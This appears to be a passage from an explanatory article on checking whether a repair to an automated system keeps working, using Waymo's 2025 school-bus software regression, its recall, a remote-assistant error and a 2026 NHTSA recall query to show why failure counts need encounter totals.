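A repair can also stop working later, when customers, documents or the supplier's model change. The insurer could grade 20 randomly chosen bereavement conversations a week and investigate whenever it finds at least two failures. If the true failure rate stays at 1%, the insurer will have a false alarm about once a year. If the rate returns to 10%, the insurer will find at least two failures in 61% of weeks, so it will probably notice the problem within two weeks.

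The insurer can do this calculation because it knows how many conversations it graded. Without that number, a count of failures is very hard to interpret, as a dispute over Waymo's driverless taxis shows.

### Waymo and school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. Every US state requires vehicles to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. A case in Atlanta led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) states that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and that other such incidents were likely.

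The cause was a regression. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software release of 20 August kept that feature but changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could then treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and recorded the first known case on 22 September.

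Engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix on all the affected cars that stopped them from prioritizing getting out of the way over their duty to wait. On 10 December it filed a recall covering the 3,067 vehicles it had already updated. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect and reported no collisions. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

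Austin ISD, the city's school district, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year when it wrote to Waymo in November, an average of 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix because some cars may still have had the old software until 17 November. Later cases are more relevant. The district had reported a 20th citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), which also reports six violations in Atlanta. The Austin count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

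Austin recorded about five more violations in roughly eight weeks. If schools were open for five of those weeks, 7.5 violations would be expected at the old average rate. Even if the rate hadn't changed, there would be five or fewer about 24% of the time by chance. The fix didn't eliminate the failure, and it's unclear from these numbers whether it reduced the rate.

The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when school buses carried students, which would have narrowed the operating domain until someone had verified the fix. The district says Waymo refused. Waymo tested two cars against seven parked school buses for four hours, but afterwards "they had another two or three violations", a school official said in an article submitted to the Oregon Legislature. A test in a car park includes the bus and its lights, but not the other traffic or the remote staff who advise the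 cars.

Those staff caused one of the failures. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that the car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

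This failure had a different cause from the defect Waymo had repaired, in which the car wrongly decided that it was blocking the bus. The November fix may have worked as intended, but the result was the same for the children getting on the bus. A company should record both the outcome and the cause of each failure. If it counts only failures with the old cause, it will miss this case, and if it counts every illegal pass without separating the causes, it may wrongly conclude that the fix did nothing.

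### What the school-bus figures can show

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

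NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Even the total wouldn't give a failure rate, which also requires the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. Suppose they met 10,000 before the fix and illegally passed 20, a rate of 0.2%, and have passed 30 since. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but its effect depends entirely on the number of later encounters. All these figures are invented:

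| Stopped buses met since the fix | Failure rate since the fix | Change from 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.6% | Three times as high |
| 15,000 | 0.2% | None |
| 100,000 | 0.03% | 85% lower |

There have probably been many more encounters since the fix than before it, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. The fix may therefore have brought a large improvement or none, even though most incidents came after it. Those later incidents do show that the problem did not end on 17 November.

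Waymo's reply has the same gap. If its cars had met 3,000 stopped buses since March and illegally passed none, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1%. But having no citations is weaker evidence than having no violations. The first known case, in September 2025, produced no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded cases are probably only a fraction of the total, because school buses in many places don't have enforcement cameras.

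Still, the change since March is hard to dismiss. At its earlier average, Austin would have recorded 15 violations in ten school weeks. If the district kept watching as closely and the cars kept driving the same routes at the same hours, months without a citation would mean that something had improved, though the cause may have been a later update or better instructions for remote staff rather than the November fix. The cars may therefore stop much more reliably now, even though most of the known incidents came after the repair.

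Waymo could settle much of this by publishing, for each software version, how many stopped school buses its cars met and how many they illegally passed. The cars' recordings should contain most of that information, although a car that fails to recognise a bus may not log the encounter. Where buses have cameras, the footage provides an independent check. The query was still open in mid-November and could lead to a further recall, but opening it did not establish that the fix had failed.
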